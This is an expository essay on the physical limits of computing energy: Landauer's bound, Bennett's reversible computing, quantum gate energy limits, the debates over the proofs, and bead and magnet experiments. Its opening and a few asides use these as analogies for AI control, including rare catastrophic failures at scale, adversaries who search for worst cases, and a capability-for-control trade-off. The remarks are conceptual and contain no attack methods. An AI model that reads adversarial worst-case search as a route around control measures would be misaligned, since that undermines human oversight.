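A worst-case theorem becomes a practical forecast when an adversary searches for the worst case, or when a system handles enough prompts to reach it by chance. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce a one-in-a-billion failure about once a day. That hardly matters if the failure is a wrong date in a history essay, but it may matter a great deal if the failure is help with a weapon, which people will also seek on purpose.

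Avoiding a proven limit can mean giving up something else. Bohm kept hidden variables by accepting instant influence at a distance, and generators achieve validity by giving up breadth. Reversible computers avoid one limit on energy use by never erasing information, which has its own drawbacks. An AI system that people can check may have to be less capable. Yampolskiy describes an equilibrium at which people give up some capability in return for some control, and accepts that such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. No theorem prevents anyone from building one, but a company that did so would be competing with others that had given up less capability.

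## Energy limits that were avoided by dropping an assumption

Scientists have argued since the 1940s about how little energy a computer can use. Two limits that experts took seriously each turned out to depend on an assumption that designers could drop, though doing so had a drawback in both cases.

### Von Neumann's claim about every step

In a 1949 lecture, John von Neumann claimed that a computer at temperature $T$ must release at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat for every elementary act of information processing. He counted each choice between two alternatives and each transmission of one bit. Here $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts a temperature into the typical energy of one particle's random motion. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is

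$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}.$$

This minimum is tiny. A chip with a billion circuits, each switching three billion times a second, would have to release only about 9 milliwatts of heat. Conventional chips of the 2010s still used thousands of times the minimum, so the limit was not holding engineers back, but it implied that their progress would eventually have to stop.

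The claim goes back to a thought experiment that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1929. A box at temperature $T$ contains a single gas molecule. Someone slides in a partition, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets it push the partition into the empty half. As the gas doubles its volume, it does work equal to $kT \ln 2$. Repeating this would turn heat from the surroundings into work with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Szilard concluded that finding out which half the molecule is in must dissipate at least as much energy as the expansion yields.

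Around 1950, Léon Brillouin and Dennis Gabor seemed to confirm this by working out how someone might find the molecule. In their schemes, the observer used up a photon, a particle of light, which needed enough energy to stand out from the glow of the warm box. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer pointed out in *Information Is Physical* (1991) that neither they nor many later writers had asked how anyone knew this was the least wasteful method. They had shown that some measurements use up energy, but they had not ruled out less wasteful ones they hadn't thought of. Similarly, an argument that AI cannot be controlled because the known methods fail doesn't rule out methods no one has thought of yet.

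Landauer found a similar mistake in communication theory. Claude Shannon had calculated that sending a bit along one kind of noisy line takes at least $kT \ln 2$ of energy if the receiver dissipates the energy of the signal. Later authors treated this special case as a universal law. Landauer replied that people can also send bits in ways the calculation doesn't cover, such as mailing a floppy disk.

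### Landauer's narrower claim

Landauer corrected von Neumann's claim in a 1961 paper, *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. He tied the minimum heat release only to logically irreversible operations, whose input cannot be recovered from their output. Erasing a bit is the simplest example. The laws of mechanics never turn two different states of the whole world into the same state. If a computer sets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, two states of the memory become one, so the difference between them must be preserved in the surroundings. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least $k \ln 2$, which requires releasing at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. This is the Landauer bound, and experiments support it, although critics dispute the proof.

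A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Von Neumann's claim implies that the gate must dissipate a minimum amount of energy, but Landauer's argument doesn't, because the input can be worked out from the output.

An AND gate does lose information. It outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose the four possible pairs of inputs are equally likely, so that each pair carries 2 bits of information. An output of 1 reveals both inputs. An output of 0, which occurs three times in four, leaves three equally likely pairs, so $\log_2 3$ or about 1.58 bits are missing. The average loss is

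$$\tfrac{3}{4} \log_2 3 \approx 1.19 \text{ bits},$$

and the gate must release at least $3.4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules on average at 300 kelvin.

A designer can avoid this loss by keeping the inputs. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It passes $a$ and $b$ through unchanged and flips $c$ if $a$ and $b$ are both 1. If $c$ starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of $a$ and $b$. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits, so the gate loses no information and Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the energy it uses. Toffoli gates can compute anything that ordinary gates can, given enough bits with known starting values.

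Landauer realized in 1961 that a machine could save the bits it would otherwise lose. But the saved bits pile up, and he thought someone would eventually have to erase them, so saving them would only postpone the energy use. He wrote in his abstract that computing machines "inevitably involve" logically irreversible functions. He had narrowed the claim von Neumann made twelve years earlier, but the practical conclusion was still much the same, that useful computing requires energy at nearly every step.

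### Compute, copy, uncompute

Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett found the way round twelve years later. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to make any general-purpose computer logically reversible at every step. His method has three stages:

1. The machine runs the program and records on a "history tape" which rule it applied at each step.
2. It copies the answer onto a blank tape.
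3. It runs the first stage backwards, using the history tape to undo each step and clearing the tape as it goes.

At the end, the machine holds the original input and the answer, and its other tapes are blank again.

Three Toffoli gates can compute whether $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 1 without erasing any bits. The computation uses two extra bits that start as 0. The first gate puts the AND of $a$ and $b$ into one extra bit. The second combines that bit with $c$ and puts the answer into the other. The first extra bit is no longer needed, but erasing it would release heat. Instead, the third gate repeats the first, which clears the bit without changing the answer. It flips the bit from 1 back to 0 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and otherwise leaves it at 0.

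This works because the garbage isn't random. Bennett (1973) noted that a machine can't reversibly clear a tape of random data, but it can clear a history tape, because that tape duplicates information the machine can produce again. Landauer had assumed that erasing unwanted bits was the only way to get rid of them. In France, Yves Lecerf had described a reversible computer in 1963, but he apparently didn't know of Landauer's argument and did not pursue the idea, and nobody applied it to this limit for another ten years.

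Logical reversibility does not by itself make a machine efficient, and Bennett said only that his result made very efficient computers plausible. Landauer came to agree, and in *Information Is Physical* he compared a reversible computer to an electron drifting along a wire. Thermal motion moves the machine randomly back and forth through its sequence of states, while a small force gives it an average forward speed. If friction is proportional to speed, as it is for electric currents, running at half the speed releases half as much heat per step, so the heat per step can be made far smaller than $kT$ by running slowly enough.

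Noise can also knock a bit into the wrong state. According to Landauer, designers can make such errors as rare as they like by using stronger forces and changing them slowly enough, but some errors remain for any given design and speed. Designers can also have the machine detect and correct its errors. The machine must then erase its record of each error, which uses energy in proportion to the error rate. Fast and nearly error-free computing therefore still uses energy, but there is no longer a fixed minimum amount for each step.

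In a review article, Bennett (1982) also changed the account of Szilard's box by arguing that an observer can in principle find the molecule reversibly. The unavoidable energy dissipation comes from erasing the record of one measurement to make room for the next. Szilard was right that the second law would survive, but for half a century most physicists wrongly attributed the dissipation to measurement.

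Avoiding the energy limit this way takes more time and memory. In a set of lecture slides, Bennett says the basic method turns a program of $T$ steps into one of $2T$ steps and needs extra memory proportional to $T$. A program that runs for a trillion steps therefore needs room for about a trillion history entries, however little memory it used before.

The slides compare the saved results to stepping stones laid across a river. A person can place or pick up a stone only while standing on the one before it. With enough stones, they can lay a complete row and then pick it up again. With only two, they can still reach the third position by placing stones at positions 1 and 2, going back for the first, and placing it at 3. Bennett later used this idea to save memory. Each additional stone roughly doubles the distance a person can cover, but covering twice the distance takes about three times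 as many moves. A designer can therefore use less memory by taking more time, but cannot minimize both at once.

Bennett's method also requires a small amount of energy to erase the input if nobody wants to keep it. As Landauer observed, this energy is proportional to the length of the input, which may be far smaller than the number of steps in the program.

### Reversible hardware

A reversible program saves no energy on a chip that turns all the energy it draws into heat. In ordinary chips, a bit is 1 when a capacitor holds a charge. Connecting a capacitor of capacitance $C$ directly to a supply at voltage $V$ draws energy $CV^2$, half of which turns into heat at once. The other half turns into heat when the bit returns to 0.

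So-called adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually and later let the charge flow back to the supply. If the circuit has resistance $R$ and each ramp lasts for a time $\tau$ much longer than $RC$, the ramp wastes only about

$$\frac{RC}{\tau}\, CV^2.$$

A ramp lasting $100RC$ releases a fiftieth as much heat as sudden charging does.

Engineers have measured such savings on real chips. In September 2025 the London company Vaire Computing reported that its first test chip, Ice River, had recovered energy in an array of capacitors and in a shift register, a circuit that passes bits along a line. The company made the chip with a standard manufacturing process. Vaire did not demonstrate computation with reversible logic gates, which would take advantage of Bennett's result. It plans a 2027 processor for running trained AI models.

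Slow switching can reduce energy loss even without reversible logic. Engineers at Yokohama National University built a small superconducting microprocessor called MANA, in which each switching element releases about $1.4 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, half of von Neumann's figure for a warm room. But the chip works at 4.2 kelvin, and at that temperature each element releases about 35 times $kT \ln 2$. The refrigerator also uses far more energy than the chip.

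Speed is one of several things that keep reversible chips from competing. Ramps that are ten times slower cut the heat per step about tenfold, but a customer who wants the same number of results per second must then buy ten times as many circuits.

Leakage limits how far slowing down can help. Transistors let a little current through even when they are off, so a longer step leaks more energy. If a step lasts $\tau$, and the ramps waste $a/\tau$ while leakage wastes $b\tau$, the total waste per step is lowest at $\tau = \sqrt{a/b}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{ab}$. The extra memory for Bennett's history tape also leaks energy.

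The chip also needs a clock, usually an oscillating circuit, that produces the ramps and takes the energy back. An oscillator with quality factor $Q$ loses about $2\pi/Q$ of its energy in each cycle. If $Q$ is 100, the loss is about 6%, so the chip can recover at most about 94%, however good its gates are.

No known law of physics sets the size of any of these losses, and better transistors or oscillators would reduce them. But more than fifty years after Bennett's paper, nearly all computers still erase information constantly. Von Neumann's limit was wrong in principle, but a prediction based on it that commercial computers would keep dissipating at least $kT \ln 2$ per step would have been right so far.

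### The energy needed for an accurate quantum gate

The second limit concerns error directly. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A quantum gate is an operation that changes a qubit's state. The qubit is often an atom, or an electrical circuit that behaves like one, and engineers carry out a gate by sending it a pulse of laser light or microwaves of the right strength and duration.

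In 2002 Julio Gea-Banacloche, a physicist at the University of Arkansas, argued that the error of such a gate falls only in inverse proportion to the energy of the pulse, so making errors ten times rarer would take ten times as much energy. This is because a pulse consists of photons. If it contained an exact number of them, an atom that absorbed one would leave the pulse one photon short. The number of photons left would then record whether the atom had absorbed one, and that record would destroy the combination of 0 and 1 that the gate was supposed to create.

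A laser pulse largely avoids this because its number of photons is uncertain. If the average is $\bar{n}$, the count typically varies by about $\sqrt{\bar{n}}$, which hides the loss of one photon. But the strength of the pulse is then slightly uncertain too, and so is the timing of its waves. Vuglar and Gea-Banacloche (2023), in *Recycling of a quantum field and optimal states for single-qubit rotations*, give the resulting error for a gate that turns a definite 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1:

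$$\epsilon = \frac{\pi^2}{64\bar{n}} + \frac{1}{16\bar{n}} \approx \frac{0.22}{\bar{n}}.$$

The first term comes from the uncertain number of photons and the second from the uncertain timing. Reaching an error of one in 10,000 takes about 2,200 photons, and reaching one in a million takes about 220,000.

Gea-Banacloche thought that the limit was more general. In a working paper, *Minimum energy needed to perform a quantum logical gate*, he proposed that any system that switches a gate on and off within a time $T$, with an error probability below $\epsilon$, needs energy of at least about

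$$E_{\min} \sim \frac{\hbar}{\epsilon T},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. He called this a postulate, supported it with worked examples involving light pulses and colliding particles, and asked readers to help him find a proof. He also gave an exception himself: if the interaction is always on, so that nothing has to switch it, the limit disappears. In a 2005 paper, *Note on "Hyperfine coherence in the presence of spontaneous photon scattering"*, he wrote that nobody had yet found a counterexample.

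The University of Arkansas press release *Energy Needs May Limit Size, Ability of Quantum Computers* reported Gea-Banacloche's estimate that a quantum computer whose qubits keep their state for only ten microseconds would need at least 10 megawatts, about as much as a small town. He added, "It's not an impossibility", and said that the figure showed the importance of longer-lasting qubits and better error correction.

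### Objections to the model

The first objections concerned the physics of the pulse. Wayne Itano (2003), in *Comment on "Some implications of the quantum nature of laser fields"*, objected that Gea-Banacloche had treated an atom in open space as if it were in a mirrored cavity. An atom in a cavity can reabsorb a photon it emits because the photon stays nearby, but in open space the photon flies away.

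The model also led to a paradox. Widening a laser beam while keeping it equally bright at the atom adds photons to the pulse, so the formula predicts a smaller error, even though the added photons pass nowhere near the atom. Itano argued that the quantum nature of laser light adds no error beyond spontaneous emission, an excited atom's tendency to give off a photon at random. Engineers could make that error as small as they liked with a short and intense enough pulse.

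In *Reply to "Comment on 'Some implications of the quantum nature'"*, Gea-Banacloche answered that his estimates were "not 'invalid,' only too conservative". Andrew Silberfarb and Ivan Deutsch's newer model of an atom in open space gave an error of $0.93/\bar{n}$ for flipping a qubit, compared with $0.62/\bar{n}$ in his own model. Once he counted photons emitted in every direction, only the part of the pulse close to the atom mattered, so a wide beam wastes most of its photons and needs more energy than his formula required.

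Itano's remedy leads back to the same limit. Halving the duration of the pulse halves the error from spontaneous emission, but the field must then be twice as strong to complete the same operation. Doubling the field quadruples the energy density, and the pulse is half as long, so halving the error doubles the energy needed.

Laboratory experiments were also far from the limit. Van Enk and Kimble, in *On the classical character of control fields in quantum information processing* (2001), estimated that flipping a trapped ion in a typical experiment took about a billion photons, and that this entangled the light and the ion by only about two parts in a hundred million of the possible maximum. In a separate response to Itano, another *Reply to "Comment on 'Some implications of the quantum nature'"*, they wrote that this effect is usually much smaller than spontaneous emission but is not zero.

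The exchange corrected the details of the limit but did not change its main conclusion. That conclusion depended on a separate assumption, that the gate consumes the energy its pulse has to contain. It does not have to, because an atom absorbs at most one photon from a pulse of thousands, so nearly all of the energy remains after the gate. Landauer had warned about this assumption in 1991, when he described earlier attempts to use the uncertainty principle to infer the energy a fast operation loses from the energy it involves.

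### Correcting the pulse between gates

Gea-Banacloche and Ozawa concluded in *Minimum-energy pulses for quantum logic cannot be shared* (2006) that reusing a pulse, the obvious way to save energy, doesn't work. They proved that if one pulse performs the same operation on $N$ atoms, the worst-case error grows as $N^2/\bar{n}$, where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of photons in the pulse. Separate errors would add up to only about $N/\bar{n}$. For example, flipping 100 atoms with a pulse of a million photons gives a worst-case error of about one in 400, compared with one in 40,000 if the errors simply added. Keeping the error per gate constant takes as many photons as $N$ separate pulses.

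The worst case is a set of atoms in a combination of "all 0" and "all 1". Flipping them takes $N$ photons out of the pulse in one case and adds $N$ in the other. The resulting pulses are easier to tell apart than pulses that differ by one or two photons, so the pulse keeps a clearer record of the atoms' state.

Ten years later, Ikonen, Salmilehto and Möttönen (2016) found a way to avoid this limit in *Energy-Efficient Quantum Computing*. They first examined whether "squeezed" light, which has less of one kind of uncertainty but more of another, might lower the limit, as Gea-Banacloche had wondered. They calculated that the best squeezed pulse needs only about 10% less energy than an ordinary laser pulse to flip a qubit. The error of a pulse that is used once and discarded still falls only as $1/\bar{n}$.

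Their solution was to repair the pulse after each gate. The pulse passes a series of helper qubits, each prepared in an equal combination of 0 and 1, and gives each one a half turn. A pulse that has lost energy turns the helpers too slowly, which leaves them slightly closer to their low-energy state, and the pulse gains the energy they give up. A pulse with too much energy turns them too far and loses some of the excess. The helpers also restore the timing of the waves.

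In the simulations by Ikonen and colleagues, a pulse that went from gate to gate without repair eventually produced errors half the time. When perfectly prepared helpers repaired the pulse, the error settled at a steady level, and with enough helpers it approached the minimum for a fresh pulse. One pulse could then perform any number of gates.

Preparing the helpers also takes energy, so the full scheme uses a second pulse to prepare and reset them. Errors build up slowly, but the error rate stays almost constant over many gates, after which an engineer can replace both pulses. If two pulses of 1,000 photons each served 1,000 gates, each gate would use two photons on average. In the simulations, the energy per gate fell orders of magnitude below the limit for disposable pulses.

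Gea-Banacloche and Ozawa's theorem is still correct, but it only covers pulses that nobody repairs between uses. Repairing them avoids the theorem's per-gate energy requirement, at least in theory. A theorem about a language model working alone may likewise not apply when something else checks and corrects the model's output.

Avoiding the limit would matter most for large machines. Ikonen and colleagues considered a quantum computer with 200 million qubits, enough to factor a 2,000-bit number. Typical control pulses would release about 2,000 microwatts of heat in its coldest part, but a refrigerator working at a hundredth of a kelvin can typically remove only 10. Even if every pulse had the minimum energy for a 0.1% error, the heat would be about 20 microwatts, twice what the refrigerator can remove.

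Repairing the pulses requires extra qubits, a second circulating pulse and hardware that can steer microwaves with very little loss. It also takes time, because a pulse cannot perform its next gate until it has passed all the helpers. The designers suggested sending several pulses round at once to make up for this, but they simulated only one.

Vuglar and Gea-Banacloche later worked out mathematically why the scheme succeeds, "contrary to our expectations". Reusing a pulse is harmful mainly because each gate may add or remove a photon, which makes the number of photons less certain. This affects the second pulse less, because it only moves helpers between states of nearly equal energy. Imperfect helpers leave the main pulse in a mixture of two states, but both perform the gate almost equally well. After a 25-photon pulse had lost one photon flipping an atom, about 50 helpers brought its average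 back to 24.7 photons.

The escape came fourteen years after the proposed limit, and the limit's original author confirmed how it works another seven years later. Like the original limit, though, the repair scheme relies on a model in which the atom interacts with a single kind of light wave, which is close to the assumption that Itano disputed. Vuglar and Gea-Banacloche warn that spontaneous emission would cause larger errors for atoms in open space. They think the scheme is more promising for qubits in narrow waveguides or superconducting circuits, but say a fuller model is needed to find out.

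Physicists still use the original relation where it applies. *Trade-off between complexity and energy in quantum phase estimation* (2025) assumes that more accurate gates need more energetic control fields, and uses this to find the error rate at which a whole computation takes the least energy. Even with reusable controls, a quantum computer needs a larger starting supply of energy to make smaller errors, although with a suitable design the supply does not have to grow with the number of steps. *Hamiltonian quantum gates* (2025) uses a different method and finds a similar trade-off, in which the energy a quantum computer needs can be made arbitrarily small if its builders accept unlimited complexity.

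## The energy limit on erasure, and the dispute over its proof

Reversible computers avoid von Neumann's limit by not erasing anything. A computer that erases a random bit must still release at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat on average. This limit, called the Landauer bound, counts as confirmed because no experiment designed to approach it has beaten it. But physicists, engineers and philosophers have argued for more than forty years about whether anyone has properly proved it.

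### A derivation with one molecule

Szilard's box can serve as a memory. A partition divides it in half, and the bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left wherever it started. One procedure takes two steps:

1. Take out the partition, so that the molecule wanders through the whole volume $V$.
2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until it reaches the middle. When the molecule has a volume $v$ to move in, its impacts produce an average pressure of $kT/v$, so the work is

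$$\int_{V/2}^{V} \frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT \ln 2.$$

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of this work ends up as heat in the surroundings.

That is the energy one procedure needs, but a limit has to cover every procedure. The usual argument for the limit is based on entropy. A molecule that is equally likely to be in either half has $k \ln 2$ more entropy than one that is certainly on the left, and erasure removes this entropy from the memory. Under the second law, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least $k \ln 2$ of entropy, which means at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat.

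The first two idealizations are that the piston moves infinitely slowly and that fluctuations are negligible, so the piston is under steady pressure instead of separate kicks and does not jitter. Dropping either one increases the energy that erasure requires, so they cannot have made the bound too strict. The third idealization, which matters more, is to treat a random bit as a thermal ensemble, a collection in which heat has scattered the molecules between both halves of the box. In the partitioned box, the molecule stays on one side, and the bit is random only in the sense that nobody has checked which side.

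### Does a stored bit have entropy?

Wolfgang Porod and colleagues disputed this third idealization in 1984, arguing that the logical state of a computer is not a thermodynamic ensemble and that a logically reversible operation can still waste energy. Bennett replied the same year that a computer can waste arbitrarily little energy if it runs slowly enough.

*Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure—dissipation* (Kish, Khatri and colleagues, 2014) takes the first objection further. It argues that a working memory holding a 1 does so with near certainty, so its entropy is zero both before and after erasure, and the surroundings have no entropy to absorb. On this account, heat comes from switching reliably, whether the switch writes or erases, and the minimum is about $kT \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for an error probability $\varepsilon$. An error rate of one in a billion would take about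 $21\,kT$, thirty times the Landauer bound.

They added that computers rarely erase data. To discard a file, a computer usually just moves the marker that shows where free memory begins, and in a memory of a trillion bits that marker is only about 40 bits long. But the old data stay in memory until the computer erases them by writing over them.

The philosopher John Norton agrees that the entropy argument is faulty. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he traces the extra $k \ln 2$ to a formula that physicists derived for systems in thermal equilibrium and then applied to a bit whose value is merely unknown. His test is to remove the partition that keeps the molecule in one half of the box. The molecule spreads through the whole box and does not return to being confined to one half, so entropy must have risen. If the entropy of the divided box had already included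 the extra $k \ln 2$, removing the partition would not have raised it.

Yet Norton gets the same number another way. He requires that the eraser follow a single procedure whichever bit it receives, and that the surroundings end in the same state either way, since otherwise the record has only moved there. Each starting state covers a volume of microscopic possibilities, meaning the positions and speeds of every particle in the memory and its surroundings. Under the laws of mechanics, this volume can change shape but never shrink. The final state must include the possibilities that came from 0 and those that came from 1, so its volume is at least twice that of either starting state. Entropy is $k$ times the logarithm of this volume, so it rises by at least $k \ln 2$.

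The objection from Kish and colleagues does not apply to this derivation, which allows the stored bit to have a definite value every time. Erasure requires energy because the same procedure has to work for both values.

The two derivations do disagree about biased bits. Suppose 90% of the stored bits are 0. The usual formula puts the minimum average heat at

$$-kT\,(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33\,kT,$$

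but Norton thinks that it stays at $0.69\,kT$ when both halves are the same size, and knows of no procedure that meets his two conditions and does better. One experiment bears on the formula. *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (2017) reports the work needed to erase a fraction of a bit held by a bead in water, and the result fits the usual entropy formula.

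Even defenders of the bound have had to qualify the link between logical irreversibility and heat. Bennett wrote in 2003 that erasing a random bit can be thermodynamically reversible, because it only moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings. Erasing a bit whose value is known, he wrote, creates new entropy. Maroney, in *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory*, accepts the bound as a physical limit on computers but shows that logical and thermodynamic irreversibility can each occur without the other.

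### Proofs that assume the second law

John Earman and Norton raised a different problem in 1999. By then, most physicists applied Bennett's account of Szilard's box to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones. They held that the demon can't break the second law because it must erase its memory. Earman and Norton posed a dilemma. If the demon is a physical system that obeys the second law, it fails for that reason alone, and erasure adds nothing to the explanation. If we can't assume that the demon obeys the second law, Landauer's principle needs some other support, which its defenders had not supplied.

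Bennett conceded in 2003 that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, though he thought it still explained a good deal. This is a serious concession in the debate over Maxwell's demon, but it hardly matters for computers, because an engineer who already accepts the second law can rely on whatever follows from it.

James Ladyman and colleagues made the dependence explicit in 2007. They assumed that no repeating cycle can, on average, turn heat from surroundings at one temperature into work, and then built a cycle around an eraser:

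1. Slide a partition into a one-molecule box.
2. Set a memory to record which half the molecule is in.
3. Use the record to let the molecule push the partition the right way, which yields $kT \ln 2$ of work.
4. Erase the memory.

Everything is now back where it began. If the last step released less than $kT \ln 2$, the cycle would produce net work from heat, which contradicts the assumption.

Norton objected to the third step. Thermal motion would throw about any partition light enough for one molecule to push, so nobody could collect the work as described. He thinks the same problem affects every process at molecular scale. If a process creates entropy $\Delta S$, the odds of finding it complete instead of back at its start are $e^{\Delta S/k}$ to 1. Creating only $k \ln 2$ gives odds of 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require about $3k$, more than four times as much. On this view the Landauer bound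 is a true minimum, but no device can come near it, so it is of little use to engineers.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, gave a proof that neither ignores fluctuations nor assumes that any process is reversible. It also derives the second law, in a form that applies to averages, instead of assuming it. The proof does assume that the whole system obeys the laws of mechanics, and that each source of heat starts in thermal equilibrium and independent of the memory. If a procedure takes several distinguishable states to the same final state, and $\delta_i$ is the entropy it irrecoverably creates when it starts from state $i$, then

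$$\sum_i e^{-\delta_i/k} \le 1.$$

For a bit, both values can have $\delta = k \ln 2$. A designer can also lower $\delta$ for one value, but only by raising it for the other. If erasing a 0 creates only $0.01k$ of entropy, erasing a 1 must create at least $4.6k$.

Myrvold accepts that the theorem would be of no use if Norton were right about how much every molecular process wastes. To show that Norton is wrong, Myrvold replaces the partition that the molecule pushes with an electric field that slowly drives a charged particle towards one end of the box. If the field fluctuates independently of the particle, only its average strength matters. Changing the field slowly enough then makes the average waste arbitrarily small, even though the heat in a single run may be far from the average.

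Norton still says that fluctuations prevent erasure from reaching the minimum. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to count the equipment that produces the field. Myrvold leaves it out and treats the field as set from outside on a fixed schedule, while Norton's analysis includes it. It could be true both that the heat from a memory can approach $kT \ln 2$ and that the heat from the memory and this equipment together cannot.

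### Experiments with beads and magnets

The bound went untested for about fifty years because the heat from erasing one bit is far too small to measure with a thermometer. Physicists finally tested it by tracking a particle and calculating the work and heat from its path and the known forces on it.

A group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it in full. The memory was a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, floating in water. A laser beam that jumped between two points 10,000 times a second created two traps, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, the experimenters dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the traps from more than $8\,kT$ to $2.2\,kT$, moved the water to drag the bead towards 0, and then raised the barrier again.

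The average heat fell as the procedure got longer. The researchers fitted the results and extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, which gave $0.72\,kT$, close to the predicted $0.69\,kT$. Each measurement had an error of about $0.15\,kT$. But the bead ended up in the right trap at most about 95% of the time, and the researchers averaged only over the successful runs.

They also knew where the bead started in each run, at 0 in half of the runs and at 1 in the other half, but the procedure did not use this knowledge. The heat approached $kT \ln 2$ even though each bit had a definite value. This result is evidence against the claim that erasing a definite bit releases no heat, and it fits Norton's explanation as well as the usual one.

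*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) describes a better experiment. A camera photographed a fluorescent bead every hundredth of a second, and a computer applied voltages that pushed the bead as if it were in a landscape with two valleys. The computer could create any landscape, so the barrier between the valleys could be $13\,kT$ high, enough to make erasure complete. The average work for infinitely slow erasure was $0.71 \pm 0.03\,kT$.

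The same team ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not tilt the landscape, so the bead was equally likely to finish on either side. This erased no information, and the work came to $0.05 \pm 0.03\,kT$. Some single runs of the erasure procedure used less work than the bound, and a few even drew energy from the water, but the average work did not fall below the bound.

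Experiments on other kinds of memory have given similar results, with varying precision. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong, Jeffrey Bokor and colleagues used magnetic fields to erase bits stored in tiny magnets. IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule nanomagnetic switch supports fundamental limit of computing* gives their average as about $6 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. That is twice the bound, but given the uncertainty it is consistent with the bound and also with a somewhat higher minimum. Neri and López-Suárez (2016), in *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, came close to the bound with a micromechanical device and related the heat to the chance of a failed reset.

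The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* describes a result that bears on the claim that all reliable switching wastes energy. A logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of $30\,kT$ released only $0.01\,kT$ of heat. That is about one-seventieth of the minimum from Kish and colleagues' formula, which never gives less than $0.69\,kT$, even for a switch that is wrong half the time.

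There have been fewer quantum tests. The same review reports that Yan and colleagues demonstrated a quantum version of the principle with a single trapped ion. *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (Aimet, Tajik and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on two clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. The researchers cut the link between the clouds in about two milliseconds, reconstructed the state of the resulting quantum field as it evolved, and treated one stretch of the field as the system and the rest as its environment. The changes in entropy and energy matched the theory. But the experiment did not erase a bit, and it tested an equation relating several quantities, not a minimum that a better procedure might have beaten.

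### The price of speed

Erasing quickly takes extra energy. For the bead in Lyon the average heat was about

$$kT\left(\ln 2 + \frac{8.15 \text{ s}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is how long the dragging lasts. Forty seconds gives $0.9\,kT$ and five seconds gives $2.3\,kT$. Most of the extra heat comes from friction with the water, so a memory with less friction should be faster.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, tested this with a tiny springy beam that vibrates in air about 1,090 times a second. The beam's position stores the bit. Erasing it over 20 vibrations, about 18 milliseconds, takes roughly $0.9\,kT$ of work, which matches the bead's 40-second result but is about 2,000 times faster.

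When erasure takes less than about two vibrations of the beam, the beam has no time to pass heat to the air. Erasure then resembles squeezing a gas in a sealed, insulated cylinder, where the gas heats up and becomes harder to compress. The least work for a beam with very little friction is then about $kT$ instead of $0.69\,kT$, and it rises further as the procedure gets shorter. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to find better procedures. For erasure within a single vibration, its procedure needed a quarter of the work of the simple method. For fast erasure generally, its procedures failed in at most about 1% of runs, at speeds where the simple method failed completely.

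### The energy nobody counted

Kish and Granqvist (2012), in *Energy Requirement of Control*, pointed out that the Lyon group didn't count the laser's energy use, which is far greater than the energy the bead releases. Even a 15-milliwatt beam running for 40 seconds carries 0.6 joules, about $2 \times 10^{20}$ times the Landauer bound.

Jun and colleagues deliberately left their camera, computer and lighting out of the energy count, because the principle concerns only the work done on the particle and the heat it releases. Their control experiment is the best defence of this choice. The same equipment ran in both procedures, but the work on the particle approached $kT \ln 2$ in the erasure and zero in the control, so the difference must come from the erasure. The critics can fairly say that nobody has built a complete memory, controller included, that runs anywhere near the bound.

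Kish and Granqvist also argued that control requires a minimum energy. They counted at least five yes-or-no control operations in each cycle of Szilard's engine, assigned an energy loss of $kT \ln 2$ to each, and concluded that the engine must lose more energy than it gains. If so, defending the second law would not require Landauer's principle. But the figure for each operation comes from Brillouin's principle that obtaining a bit of information always releases heat. Landauer and Bennett had rejected that principle, so someone who agrees with Bennett has no reason to accept the total.

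### The brain and the bound

People can still go wrong with a confirmed limit by applying it to something it does not cover. In his 2022 post *Brain Efficiency* on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, Jacob Cannell argued that the human brain is already close to the practical limits on energy efficiency for conventional computers. He connected this to AI forecasts. If the brain were a million times less efficient than hardware could be, an AI that had caught up with people might gain another factor of a million from better chips, perhaps very quickly. If the brain is near the limit, there is much less room for such a gain.

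By a simple estimate, the brain operates far above the Landauer bound. It runs on about 20 watts and has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse passes on one signal per second, each signal uses $2 \times 10^{-13}$ joules, nearly 70 million times the bound of $kT \ln 2$ at body temperature.

Cannell had already argued that $kT \ln 2$ is the wrong standard, because useful bits must be reliable and must be sent from one place to another. He put the energy of a reliable bit at about one electronvolt, nearly $40\,kT$. He also modelled a wire as a row of cells, each roughly a nanometre long, that must each use energy to pass the bit on. At one electronvolt per nanometre, sending a bit one millimetre takes $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$ joules, about what the brain uses for a signal.

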